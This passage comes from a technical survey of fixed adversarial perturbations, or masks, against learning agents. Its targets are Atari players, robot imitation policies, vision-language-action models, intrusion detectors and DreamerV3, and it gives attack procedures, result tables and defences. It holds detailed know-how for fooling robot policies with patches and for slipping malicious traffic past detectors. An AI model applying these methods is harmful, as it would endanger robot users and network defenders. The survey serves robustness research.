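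### Subtracting the mask

A fixed mask has a weakness that per-step attacks do not share. The same numbers appear in every frame, so a defender could estimate them by averaging and then subtract them. If μ is the average clean frame, recorded beforehand, and r is the mask, then over n frames

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}(o_t+r)-\mu\;=\;r+\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}o_t-\mu\Big)$$

The bracketed term is the error. It is zero for pixels in a constant background, as most are in Pong, so a single frame reveals the mask there. For a pixel whose brightness varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, reducing the error to 0.005 (half of a 0.01 budget) takes about (0.2/0.005)² = 1,600 independent frames, and more in practice because neighbouring frames are alike. Averaging also goes wrong if the attack changes where the agent spends its time. For example, a paddle stuck at the bottom of the screen changes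 the average there, so the defender would subtract a faint image of the paddle along with the mask.

Subtracting the previous frame from the current one cancels a fixed perturbation r without estimating it, since (o_t + r) − (o_{t−1} + r) = o_t − o_{t−1}. An agent that received only these differences would be immune to UAP-O. UAP-S repeats every four frames, so the defender would instead subtract the frame four steps earlier. Either method would also remove anything that stands still, such as an idle paddle.

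The theory of Zhang and colleagues helps explain why a mask should be easier to undo than a general attack. In their three-state environment, the best policy has a value of 100. An attacker who can show the agent any state in place of the true one reduces this to 0, while a policy that chooses at random gets 50 under the same attack. The attack works by making different states look the same. Adding one mask to every state cannot do that, except where pixels are clipped at black or white, so an agent that knew the mask could recover the true state and play as before.

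The attacker could respond by changing masks from time to time, which would force the defender to restart the estimate after each switch. The 2016 algorithm for image classifiers produced a different pattern on each run, and CopyCAT already switches between masks at every step.

No published experiment seems to estimate a fixed mask and remove it from an agent's observations. The nearest work cleans each input separately. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) notes that small changes to every pixel mostly produce frames that could never occur in the game. It trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, on clean play. The defence adds a little noise to each perturbed state, then uses the model to produce several cleaned versions. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024)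 transforms the agent's input to weaken attacks and aims to work regardless of the attacker's characteristics. Neither approach relies on the mask being the same in every frame.

### Robust training since 2023

No robust training method published between 2023 and 2026 appears to have been tested against fixed masks either. The closest is GRAD, which Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, designed for attacks that change gradually, as wind does. Besides the usual budget ε, they limit how much the perturbation p_t can change between steps:

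$$\|p_t\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\varepsilon$$

With ε̄ = 0 the perturbation never changes, so it is a fixed mask. GRAD trains the agent and an attacker against each other. Each side keeps a growing collection of policies, and every new policy learns to do as well as possible against a mixture of the other side's collection. This discourages the agent from preparing for only one kind of attack.

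GRAD agents averaged a 45% higher return than the strongest earlier method under gradual attacks on their observations, in tests on five simulated robots with ε̄ usually a fifth of ε. Liang and colleagues also varied ε̄, the limit on how much the perturbation could change between steps. An attack on another robust agent was effective at ε̄ = 0.02 and became weaker as the limit grew. In principle, a freer attacker can do anything a restricted one can, so the freer attackers had evidently not learned the best attack. The attack also weakened as ε̄ approached zero, which suggests that constant perturbations are somewhat weaker on these robots. Liang and colleagues used a trained attack policy rather than a precomputed mask, and they left agents that learn from pixels to future work.

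A defence that withstands every perturbation within a budget also withstands every mask within that budget. Withstanding one per-step attack does not guarantee this. In Pong, Visual Foresight stopped FGSM completely but failed against OSFW(U), and the SA-MDP agent at ε = 0.02 did worse under the masks than under FGSM.

Tests on robots can also mislead because a policy that resists masks based on its critic may only be resisting a weak attack. Tekgul and Marchal's masks for Walker2d and Humanoid are designed to lower the critic's estimate of future return, and the agents they tested came from Zhang and colleagues' published work. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, a per-step attack with the same aim reduced an ordinary Walker2d agent's return only from 4,620 to 4,589. An attack that first learned its own estimate of each action's value reduced it to 914.

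A defence aimed only at masks could also ask less of the agent than SA-MDP does. If ℓ(s + r) is the penalty in state s under perturbation r, then

$$\max_{r}\sum_s \ell(s+r)\ \le\ \sum_s\max_{r_s}\ell(s+r_s)$$

because the right side allows a different perturbation in every state. SA-MDP training reduces the right side. Training on the left side would demand less, and might avoid some of the loss that took the Freeway agent from 34 points to 30. The retrained image classifiers are a warning, though, since a new universal perturbation still fooled them on 76% of images.

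## 2025–2026: fixed perturbations outside games, on robot policies and intrusion detectors

Most of the robot policies that researchers have attacked with fixed perturbations were trained by behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning that uses no reward. A person demonstrates a task many times, and a network learns to produce the same movements from the same camera images.

Training on demonstrations makes one part of the attack easier because every image comes with the action the expert took. The attacker can therefore maximize the same loss that the developers minimized during training, whereas an attacker on Atari has to assume that the victim's own choice is correct. If the developers publish the demonstrations along with the weights, the attacker does not need to record the victim. But these policies usually have no critic or Q-values, so the attacker cannot single out critical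 states as UAP-S does, and instead fits the mask to every recorded image.

These studies also measure damage differently, by the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. A mask that makes the arm hesitate does not lower the success rate if the arm still finishes, but a single bad grip can make the attempt fail.

### One mask against five kinds of imitation policy

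Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, compared how five kinds of behaviour cloning withstand a fixed mask. Their attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(s+\delta),a)\big]$$

where D is the set of demonstrations, s an image, a the expert's action and 𝓛 the loss used to train that particular policy. The search runs as follows:

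1. Start with an empty mask and add it to every image in D.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each batch of images, and sum the gradients over the whole set.
3. Move every pixel of the mask by a small fixed step in the direction of the sum's sign, and cut the mask back to the budget.
4. Repeat with the new mask for a fixed number of passes.

With a single pass and a step of ε, this would be OSFW(U) with the expert's actions in place of the victim's. Later passes compute the gradients with the current mask applied, a correction that OSFW(U) lacks. The mask can start at zero, unlike in the KL-loss procedure described earlier, because a policy never reproduces its demonstrations exactly, so its loss has a gradient even on clean images.

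The five policies differ in how they turn an image into a movement, and the attacker uses a different loss for each.

| Policy | How it chooses an action | What the attacker maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | Outputs the action directly | Squared distance from the expert's action |
| LSTM-GMM | Uses a memory of earlier images and outputs a mixture of bell curves over actions | Improbability of the expert's action |
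| Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) | Gives each candidate action an "energy" and picks the lowest | Energy of the expert's action relative to others |
| Diffusion policy (DP) | Starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action sequence remains | Error in predicting the noise |
| VQ-BeT | Predicts codes for short chunks of movement, then adds a fine correction | Errors in the codes and the correction |

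Kalra and colleagues tested them on three simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark. A robot arm raises a small cube in Lift, moves a soda can from one bin to another in Can, and fits a square nut over a rod in Square. The attack altered the images from a front camera and a wrist camera, each 84 by 84 pixels, but not the readings of the arm's position. The budget was 0.0625, or 16 grey levels, about six times the largest in the main Atari comparison. Each success rate below comes from 150 attempts.

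| Policy | Lift, clean | Lift, mask | Can, clean | Can, mask | Square, clean | Square, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| IBC | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| DP | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| VQ-BeT | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

Kalra and colleagues summarize this as a cut of at least 65% in average task success. The figure holds for averages over the five policies, which fall by 65% on Lift (from 0.94 to 0.33) and by about 98% on the other two tasks. It does not hold for every policy, since IBC lost less than a tenth of its success on Lift.

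IBC therefore resisted the attack best, but only on Lift, the easiest task. It could hardly do Can or Square even without an attack, so its results there don't measure its robustness. DP and VQ-BeT kept some of their success on Lift, with standard deviations of about 0.35 over three random seeds, so the attack must have nearly failed in some runs and almost completely succeeded in others. On Can and Square, the success rate of every policy that could do the task dropped to 5% or less. Kalra and colleagues suggest that IBC benefits from comparing many sampled actions, and DP from the randomness in its denoising. For DP and VQ-BeT, the results on Can and Square suggest the simpler explanation that lifting a cube requires less precise movement than fitting a nut over a rod.

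They also varied the budget on Lift from 0 to 0.125, doubling it after the first nonzero value. Most policies lost much of their success even at small budgets, and IBC again held up best.

### Random noise and masks from other policies

As a control, Kalra and colleagues added random noise with the same budget. The noise had little effect on four of the policies, but it cut LSTM-GMM's success on Lift to 0.41. Part of that policy's collapse under the mask therefore does not depend on a carefully chosen direction.

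They then computed masks on one policy and applied them to another, either a separately trained policy of the same kind (grey-box) or a policy of a different kind (black-box). The table leaves out IBC, whose success hardly changed in any of these tests, and gives only the strongest of the four black-box masks in each case.

| Task and victim | Random noise | Mask from the same kind of policy | Strongest mask from another kind |
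|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, Vanilla BC | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Lift, LSTM-GMM | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Lift, DP | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Lift, VQ-BeT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Can, Vanilla BC | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Can, LSTM-GMM | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Can, DP | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Can, VQ-BeT | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Square, Vanilla BC | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Square, LSTM-GMM | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
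| Square, DP | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Square, VQ-BeT | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

On Lift, a mask computed for one diffusion policy barely affected another trained the same way, although a mask computed for the victim itself halved its success rate. On the harder tasks, masks computed for other policies often worked. Masks computed on DP transferred best, but DP was hard to attack with black-box masks, and on Square it kept at least 87% success under every one.

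Kalra and colleagues report that perturbations transferred between algorithms cut success by up to 88% on Lift, 99% on Can and 100% on Square. The Lift and Square figures both come from LSTM-GMM, whose success rate drops from 0.95 to 0.11 on Lift and from 0.51 to 0.00 on Square, but random noise alone lowers it to 0.41 on each task. The Can figure is more convincing, because Vanilla BC keeps a success rate of 0.72 under random noise and falls to 0.01 under the mask from DP.

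All five kinds of policy use the same image encoder architecture, ResNet-18, to turn pixels into a shorter list of features. This may explain some of the transfer. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether the cause is shared visual features, similar networks, similar losses or the tasks themselves.

### An earlier fixed mask on diffusion policies

*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) had already attacked an imitation policy with a fixed perturbation, computed from the training data and added to every frame, as well as with perturbations computed at each step. Kalra and colleagues nonetheless include it among earlier attacks on behaviour cloning that they describe as "limited to only online white-box attacks", meaning that the attacker computed a new perturbation for each input. Their comparison of five algorithms and their tests of transfer are new.

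A diffusion policy is awkward to attack because it produces each movement through a long chain of denoising steps, and the gradient has to pass back through all of them. Chen and colleagues avoided the chain by attacking one step at a time. They take a recorded action sequence τ, add random noise n to it, and ask the network to predict that noise from the noisy actions and the perturbed image I + δ. The attacker maximizes the error

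$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,n_\theta(\tau+n,\;k,\;I+\delta)-n\,\big\|_2^2$$

where n_θ is the network's prediction and k the position in the chain. A targeted version replaces τ with an action sequence that the attacker wants and minimizes the error instead, so that the network comes to treat the chosen movement as the natural one. For the fixed mask, the attacker averages over the training set in batches of 64 images, for ten passes.

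Chen and colleagues tested both forms at the same budget, 0.03, a comparison that Kalra and colleagues did not make. The table shows results for transformer-based policies that learned from skilled demonstrators. For PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target area, the number is the share of the target covered.

| Attack | PushT | Can | Lift | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
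| Random noise | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Fixed mask, targeted | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Fixed mask, untargeted | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Per-step, targeted | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Per-step, untargeted | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

On Square, the fixed mask is almost as effective as an attack recomputed for every input. On Lift, the robot still succeeds 94% of the time under the targeted mask, but only 2% of the time when the same attack is recomputed for every input. How much reusing one mask weakens the attack thus depends heavily on the task, and the loss is largest where the robot has the most room for error.

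The per-step attack is also slow. With 50 gradient steps, it took about 1.3 seconds for each targeted perturbation on the Lift policy and 1.8 seconds for each untargeted one. An attack through the whole denoising chain took more than a minute. These times are too slow for a robot that needs a new plan several times a second, so the strong results in the last two rows assume that the simulator pauses for each attack.

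Chen and colleagues also found that, on 1,000 training images, a successful perturbation shifted the encoder's features much further than random noise did. They conclude that the encoder is the weak part. If so, masks should transfer most easily between policies whose encoders learned similar features, which fits the transfer that Kalra and colleagues found.

### From masks to patches

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the usual formal description of a patch, which replaces pixels instead of adding to them:

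$$\tilde{x}=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot \delta$$

Here M is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixelwise multiplication. The constraint on the attacker is the area of the patch.

Chen and colleagues computed a patch covering about 5% of the image and tested it as a thin box lying at a random place on the simulated table. For comparison, they also tested a box showing random noise. On the Toolhang task, where the robot assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it, the transformer policy succeeded in 86% of attempts with an empty table, 12% with the random box and 2% with the adversarial one, so nearly all the damage came from putting an unfamiliar object on the table. On Can, the random box did no harm (94% success), while the adversarial one cut success to 44%. On Lift, neither box affected a policy with a convolutional network.

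Work in 2025 and 2026 moved on to vision-language-action models (VLAs). In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a single patch that would work on models whose weights the attacker does not have. They optimized it on one surrogate, OpenVLA, and tested it on other models.

Their argument for transfer concerns the features that the image encoder hands to the language model. Suppose that the victim's features are roughly a linear function A of the surrogate's features, with a residual that changes by at most ε_E when someone adds the patch. If the patch moves the surrogate's features by Δz, it moves the victim's by Δg, and

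$$\|\Delta g\|_2\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon_E$$

where σ_min(A), the smallest singular value of A, says how much A shrinks the direction that it shrinks most. An attacker who pushes the surrogate's features far enough is then sure to move the victim's as well.

The evidence for the assumption is weaker than the bound requires. A linear map explained only about 65% of the variance in the target's features. Lu and colleagues also found that the best-aligned directions in the two feature spaces correlate almost perfectly, but σ_min depends on the worst-aligned direction. The bound therefore gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works. A large shift in features also may not produce a wrong movement.

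The optimization pastes the patch onto recorded images at random positions and angles and pushes the surrogate's features away from their clean values. Before each patch update, Lu and colleagues also compute a small, invisible perturbation for each image that counteracts the patch, so the patch must succeed on a harder target. They add one loss that draws the attention of the instruction's words towards the patch, and another that makes the patch's features resemble those of phrases such as "pick up" or "left" and differ from those of the actual instruction.

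The attacked policies were versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster relative of OpenVLA. They were tested on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. Each average below covers 400 attempts. The earlier patches were made using six objectives from previous work, including UADA.

| Victim | Surrogate's training data | No patch | Strongest earlier patch | Patch of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
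| One model for all four groups | Simulated tasks | 98.3% | 41.3% | 5.8% |
| One model for all four groups | Real-robot recordings | 98.3% | 65.0% | 40.3% |
| Separate model for each group | Simulated tasks | 97.0% | 60.8% | 43.5% |
| Separate model for each group | Real-robot recordings | 97.0% | 84.5% | 61.5% |

Lu and colleagues label rows "physical" when the surrogate was trained on real-robot recordings. The victims in those rows still ran in the simulator, so the figures do not measure how well a printed patch would work in front of a real camera. The comparison also lacks a harmless patch, which the Toolhang result shows to be a serious omission. Lu and colleagues did place the patches where they would not hide the objects in the scene.

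The refinements contribute little. Removing the extra perturbation, the attention loss or the phrase loss raises the success rate in the last row from 61.5% to between 62.3% and 63.5%, which is within the roughly 2.4 points (one standard error) that chance alone produces with 400 attempts. Most of the effect comes from disturbing the shared features. Without the losses that push the features apart, the success rate rises to 85.8%, about the same as with the earlier patches.

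All of these victims learned from demonstrations. Lu and colleagues mention VLAs refined with reinforcement learning only as background and do not test one. None of this work tests whether training by reward makes a VLA easier or harder to attack with a fixed patch.

### Patches prepared from a few frames, or wrapped around objects

The patch of Lu and colleagues assumes that the attacker has a large set of recordings. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, returned to OSFW's assumption that the attacker sees only the first part of a run. The attacker computes a patch from those frames and leaves it in place for the rest of the run. The method uses the model's attention maps to place the patch on the image region that matters most to the instruction, then optimizes the patch to break the link between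 the instruction and the target object and to make the arm's path more curved. They report lower success rates in simulation and on real robots, making this one of the few fixed attacks on VLAs with a physical test.

Other 2026 attacks wrap the pattern around an object so that it stays in view when the camera moves. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) projects the patch onto a sphere in the robot's workspace and optimizes it using only the model's outputs, not its gradients. *UniTexture* (2026) optimizes the texture of one object across many tasks. It measures the attack in each model's own action format, because OpenVLA picks movements from a list of tokens while the π family generates continuous movements.

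The attacks differ in aim as well as shape. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a natural-looking patch that drives the robot towards one chosen action whenever it is visible, the physical counterpart of a per-action mask. In *VLA-Hijack* (2026), the patch draws the model's attention away from the robot's own arm and onto itself, and any wrong movement counts as success. This patch is again tested on models that the attacker did not use. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) distinguishes steering the robot's movement from choosing which object it should fail to handle.

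### Intrusion detectors that learn by reward

An intrusion detector watches the connections in a computer network and labels each one benign or malicious. In two studies, a University of Warwick group attacked detectors trained by reinforcement learning. These detectors are the only targets in this section trained that way, though their rewards are unusual.

In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN agent on CICIDS2018, a public data set of labelled network traffic. (They are a different team from the one behind SA-MDP.) Each record summarizes one connection in 76 numbers. The agent receives a record as its state and chooses a label as its action, and its reward depends on whether the label is right. During training, the program draws two records at random and treats one as the current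 state and the other as the next. As usual for DQN, each update moves the Q-value of the chosen label towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. This second term is tiny because the discount factor γ is only 0.001, and it is on average the same for both labels because the next record does not depend on the agent's choice. The agent therefore learns little more than which label earns the immediate reward, as an ordinary classifier would.

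"Universal" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in a game. The mask has to work on many separate records, as the 2016 pattern did on many photographs. There is no episode in which one wrong action leads to unfamiliar states, no stack of older frames, and no cumulative reward to reduce. The natural measure is the miss rate, the share of malicious records that the detector labels benign.

### Which numbers an attacker can change

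Unlike pixels, the numbers in a traffic record depend on one another, so a detector could easily spot a record whose packet rate did not match its packet count and duration. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 76 inputs into three groups.

| Group | Inputs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Freely changed | Packets sent, packets received, bytes sent, bytes received, duration | The mask is added, within the range found in the data |
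| Recalculated | Packets per second (sent, received, total), bytes per second, average packet size (sent, received, overall), ratio of received to sent packets | Computed again from the changed values |
| Fixed | The other 63 inputs | No change |

An attacker could change the five free inputs by padding or splitting packets, sending extra traffic or altering its timing. Adding bytes is simple, but removing them may break the attack that the traffic carries. Received packets are harder to change because they come from the other machine.

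The recalculation also means that only five inputs receive a fixed change. The rest of the perturbation varies from record to record, although the attacker does no further optimization. For example, ten extra packets raise the packet rate by 10 per second in a one-second connection and by 0.1 per second in a 100-second connection.

The budget ε applies to inputs scaled using the smallest and largest values in the data, so a small ε can still be a large change for a typical record. For example, if the longest connection in the data lasted 100 seconds, a budget of 0.01 would allow one extra second, hundreds of times the length of a connection that takes a few milliseconds.

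### The search and its results

The search follows the 2016 algorithm for image classifiers but replaces DeepFool with a targeted FGSM step towards "benign". The attacker takes 0.1% of the training records, about 600, and adds a step to the mask whenever the current mask leaves a record's label unchanged. The step uses the gradient at the clean record, so it doesn't account for the mask's existing effect.

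The search is meant to stop once the mask reaches a high fooling rate over the whole training set, in which half the records are benign. A mask that makes everything look benign changes the detector's output only on the malicious half, so its fooling rate cannot go much above 50%. A fixed mask has the same limit against a balanced policy with two actions. If the target is higher, the search runs until it reaches its maximum number of passes.

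Zhang and colleagues also proposed a different objective. Let h(x) be the activations of the detector's last hidden layer for input x. They maximize the Pearson correlation between the activations for the mask alone and for the masked record:

$$J=\operatorname{PCC}\big(h(\delta),\ h(x+\delta)\big)$$

A high value means the mask dominates the detector's computation, whichever record it is applied to. The formula does not include the benign label. It presumably works because the detector classifies the mask alone as benign traffic, and every masked record then looks similar to the mask.

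The detector was 99.78% accurate on 388,360 test records, so it missed at most about 0.6% of the malicious ones. The next table gives approximate miss rates under attack, and the rates for the masks are averages over 80 runs. BIM is an iterated version of FGSM, close to PGD. The same rules limit which inputs each attack can change.

| Attack | ε = 0.010 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.040 |
|---|---|---|---|
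| FGSM or BIM, new perturbation for each record | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Fixed mask, FGSM steps towards "benign" | 20% | 35% | 40% |
| Fixed mask, correlation objective | 20% | 70% | 90% |

At the largest budget, the detector's overall accuracy falls to about 65%. Malicious records make up 38% of the test set, and missing 90% of them would account for almost all of that loss, so the detector evidently still classified the benign records correctly.

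The reused mask beats perturbations computed for each record, which is odd because a per-record attacker could always use the mask. The attacks also differ in their objective, and Zhang and colleagues did not try the correlation objective record by record. FGSM and BIM may also be a poor fit for this problem. They follow the gradient for the five free inputs, but the recalculation then changes eight others that this gradient does not account for. The rules about changes reduce BIM's effect by more than half.

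A universal mask is much easier to find for a few free inputs than for a screen. With five inputs, each pushed fully up or fully down, there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible masks at a given budget, so an attacker could try them all. An Atari mask has thousands of entries, and the best direction can vary in far more ways from one state to the next.

### A mask that reaches deep into the wrong class

The sequel, *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looked for perturbations that push a record well past the decision boundary. If the detector mislabels every point within a distance k of x + δ, it also mislabels x′ + δ for any record x′ within k of x, because adding δ to both records leaves the distance between them unchanged. A perturbation with a large k therefore works on many neighbouring records.

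To use this, the attacker takes a record that the detector still classifies correctly under the current mask and runs PGD from ten starting points. From each result, the attacker moves back towards the correct label in small gradient steps and records the distance at which the label changes. The largest of these distances is the estimate of k. The gradient of this estimate gives the direction for the next update of the mask, and the attacker then projects the mask to keep its Euclidean length within a limit.

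Zhang and colleagues say that misclassification is guaranteed within the neighbourhood, but this holds only if the walk finds the nearest point with the correct label. A walk that ends at a more distant point overestimates k, so the neighbourhood can include points that are classified correctly.

A further step redistributes the mask over the free inputs. It estimates how much each input pushes the detector towards "benign", using integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a reference record to the actual one. The attacker enlarges the changes to the most influential inputs, shrinks the others, and keeps the new mask only if it raises the miss rate on the training records. Concentrating the changes on three inputs worked best.

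On CICIDS2018, all the masks reached a miss rate of about 20% at a Euclidean budget of 0.04. At 0.09, the new mask and the 2025 correlation mask reached about 72%. The new mask kept improving until about 0.13, where the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell below 0.3. If there were no false alarms, that would mean a miss rate above 82%. The redistribution step added about 10 points at budgets of 0.04 to 0.07 and less in the middle of the range.

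The miss rate reached about 78% on UNSW-NB15, but the attack was weaker on the older NSL-KDD, where the miss rate reached only 43% even with a budget of up to 0.45. On CICIDS2018 the attack also worked against a larger DQN network and against detectors trained with PPO and A2C. Masks computed on one of these four detectors, counting the original DQN, also misled the others.

In both studies, Zhang and colleagues altered the numbers in stored records and sent no modified traffic through a network. The 2026 procedure, as they describe it, recalculates the dependent inputs and then shrinks all the changes by the same factor to bring the perturbation back to its budget. This shrinking generally breaks the ratios that the recalculation restored, so some of the altered records may not correspond to any real connection.

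## 2026: fixed masks against agents with memory, compared with per-step attacks

An intrusion detector classifies each record separately, and the Atari agents that Tekgul and colleagues attacked take at most four frames as input. Some newer agents keep a memory throughout the episode, so a change to one frame can affect decisions much later. *CIVA*, published in August 2026, tests a fixed mask and four per-step attacks on one such agent, DreamerV3, all with the same perturbation budget. The mask did more damage than all four per-step attacks in two environments, but less than three of them in Pong.

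### How DreamerV3 uses its memory

DreamerV3 belongs to a family of agents that learn a model of their environment, called a world model, and train partly on episodes imagined inside it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, a robustness benchmark for this family, describe what happens at each step:

1. An encoder network turns the new image into a short list of numbers.
2. The agent combines this list with its memory of earlier steps. The result is an internal state with two parts: h, which carries the memory forward, and z, which represents the current situation.
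3. The actor network chooses an action from h and z, and the critic network estimates the future return from the same numbers.

An altered frame leaves a four-frame stack after four decisions at most. In DreamerV3, it can influence h for much longer, but it also has to compete with everything already stored there. A very simple memory shows the second effect. Suppose that the agent keeps a running average,

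$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1}+0.1\,o_t$$

where o is a single number it observes. An error d in one observation shifts the average by 0.1d and then fades. An error that changes sign at every step never shifts it by more than about 0.1d, and settles at about 0.05d. A constant error builds up, reaching 65% of d after ten steps and eventually all of it.

The CIVA paper argues that DreamerV3's memory dilutes brief perturbations, so an attack that treats each frame separately struggles to build up an effect. A fixed mask would work better against such a memory because it adds the same perturbation to every frame.

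But memory can also prolong a perturbation's effect instead of diluting it, because a trained network learns what to remember and may store false information as readily as true. Zhang and colleagues attacked four Dreamer-type agents on 20 simulated control tasks and found that perturbations were especially harmful when they came early in an episode or were frequent. One of their attacks moves h and z as far as possible from their clean values, and they note that the resulting drift can outlast the attacked frame. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes an attack that shifts the encoder's output towards that of a different state, so that the agent plans as if it were in that state.

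### Six attacks in three environments

The CIVA researchers trained one DreamerV3 agent for each of three environments: walker walk, in which a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for walking; Pong; and Crafter, a survival game that rewards achievements. The agents see colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. The perturbation budget was 24/255, or about 0.094, more than nine times the largest budget in the main Atari comparison of 2022. They report that a much smaller budget barely harms the agent.

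Each attack began at step 200 of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The table gives the average return, with the loss relative to undisturbed play in brackets. The paper describes the average as a mean over five random seeds with one episode each.

| Attack | How it perturbs a frame | Walker walk | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 952.3 | 21 | 10.1 |
| MAD | Pushes the action probabilities away from their clean values | 934.7 (1.8%) | 7 (66.7%) | 8.1 (19.8%) |
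| DAPGD | Does the same with a different measure of distance | 773.3 (18.8%) | 19 (9.5%) | 9.1 (9.9%) |
| PA-AD | Uses an attack policy trained to lower the victim's return | 786.8 (17.4%) | 17 (19.0%) | 8.1 (19.8%) |
| Illusory | Lowers the value of the victim's action but keeps the frame plausible | 795.1 (16.5%) | 16 (23.8%) | 8.1 (19.8%) |
| Fixed mask | Adds the same pattern to every frame | 730.9 (23.3%) | 18 (14.3%) | 7.1 (29.7%) |
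| CIVA | Combines 32 stored patterns, with weights that change slowly | 704.0 (26.1%) | 3 (85.7%) | 7.1 (29.7%) |

On walker walk, the mask did more damage than any of the per-step attacks and nearly as much as CIVA. In Crafter, the mask and CIVA tied as the most damaging attacks. In Pong, the mask lowered the agent's score by only three points, compared with 14 for MAD and 18 for CIVA.

The percentage losses depend on when the attack starts and how far the return can fall. In walker walk, the agent collects about 190 of its 952 points before the attack starts, if its reward arrives evenly. CIVA removes about a third of the remaining points, and the mask removes about 29%. In Pong, a return can fall to −21, so a total defeat would count as a loss of 200%. CIVA lowered the return by 18 of a possible 42 points, to 3, which means the agent still won more points than it lost.

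The attacks also differ in how visible they are. On walker walk, the four per-step perturbations changed by an average of 9 to 20 grey levels per pixel from one frame to the next, so they would flicker. CIVA's perturbation changed by 0.65, and the mask did not change. However, the mask is conspicuous in a single frame. Its structural similarity to the original image, which is 1 when two images are identical, was 0.66 on walker walk, 0.34 in Pong (the lowest of the six attacks) and 0.53 in Crafter, where CIVA did the same damage with a score of 0.97.

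The Crafter results again show that a larger change in an agent's behaviour doesn't necessarily do more damage. DAPGD moved the action probabilities furthest from their clean values, with an average KL divergence of 1.96, but did the least damage. The mask and CIVA did the most damage with the smallest shifts, about 0.3 each.

### CIVA as a middle course

A fixed mask uses one pattern, and PGD at every frame can use any of the 12,288 directions in pixel space. CIVA restricts the attacker to combinations of 32 patterns, which it computes in advance:

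1. Let the victim play undisturbed for 200 steps, so that its memory settles.
2. For each of 600 frames, use eight steps of PGD to find a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate of future return.
3. Stack the 600 perturbations into a matrix and apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of them. Keep the strongest 32 as the columns of a matrix V.

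The second step needs a measure of what the critic expects. DreamerV3's critic does not output a single number. It divides the possible returns into ranges, ordered from low to high, and gives each a probability. CIVA lowers the average position in this order,

$$v(o)=\sum_k k\;p(k\mid o)$$

where p(k | o) is the probability of the k-th range. This avoids converting the probabilities back into a return, and lowering v still moves probability towards poor outcomes.

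The third step works because a direction found in one state is often useful in others. The researchers attribute this to the critic's gradients all passing through the encoder's short output, and to the encoder responding similarly to neighbouring frames.

While the agent runs, the perturbation for frame t is

$$\delta_t=V\alpha_t$$

where α_t holds 32 weights. CIVA starts from the previous frame's weights, takes eight gradient steps to lower v, and obtains new weights α_t*. It then moves only a quarter of the way towards them:

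$$\alpha_t=0.75\,\alpha_{t-1}+0.25\,\alpha_t^{*}$$

Finally, it clips every pixel change to the budget. With a single stored pattern and a constant weight, the perturbation would be a fixed mask.

In practice, CIVA's perturbation behaves much like a slowly changing mask, partly because its steps are small. CIVA scales each gradient step to an average of 6 grey levels per weight, but it has only 32 weights for 12,288 pixels. By the printed formulas, a step changes a typical pixel by about 0.3 grey levels, compared with 6 for the same step taken directly in pixel space. The perturbation needs many frames to grow, and then stays nearly the same from one frame to the next. Subtracting the previous frame from the current one would cancel most of it, as with a fixed mask, though nobody has tried this defence on CIVA.

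### What makes CIVA work

The researchers removed parts of the attack one at a time on walker walk.

| Version of the attack | Loss of return | Average change per pixel between frames |
|---|---|---|
| Full CIVA | 26.1% | 0.65 |
| 32 random directions instead of the critic's | 6.9% | 0.84 |
| Full-pixel search at every frame, no stored directions or smoothing | 12.6% | 3.24 |
| No smoothing of the weights | 26.8% | 1.75 |
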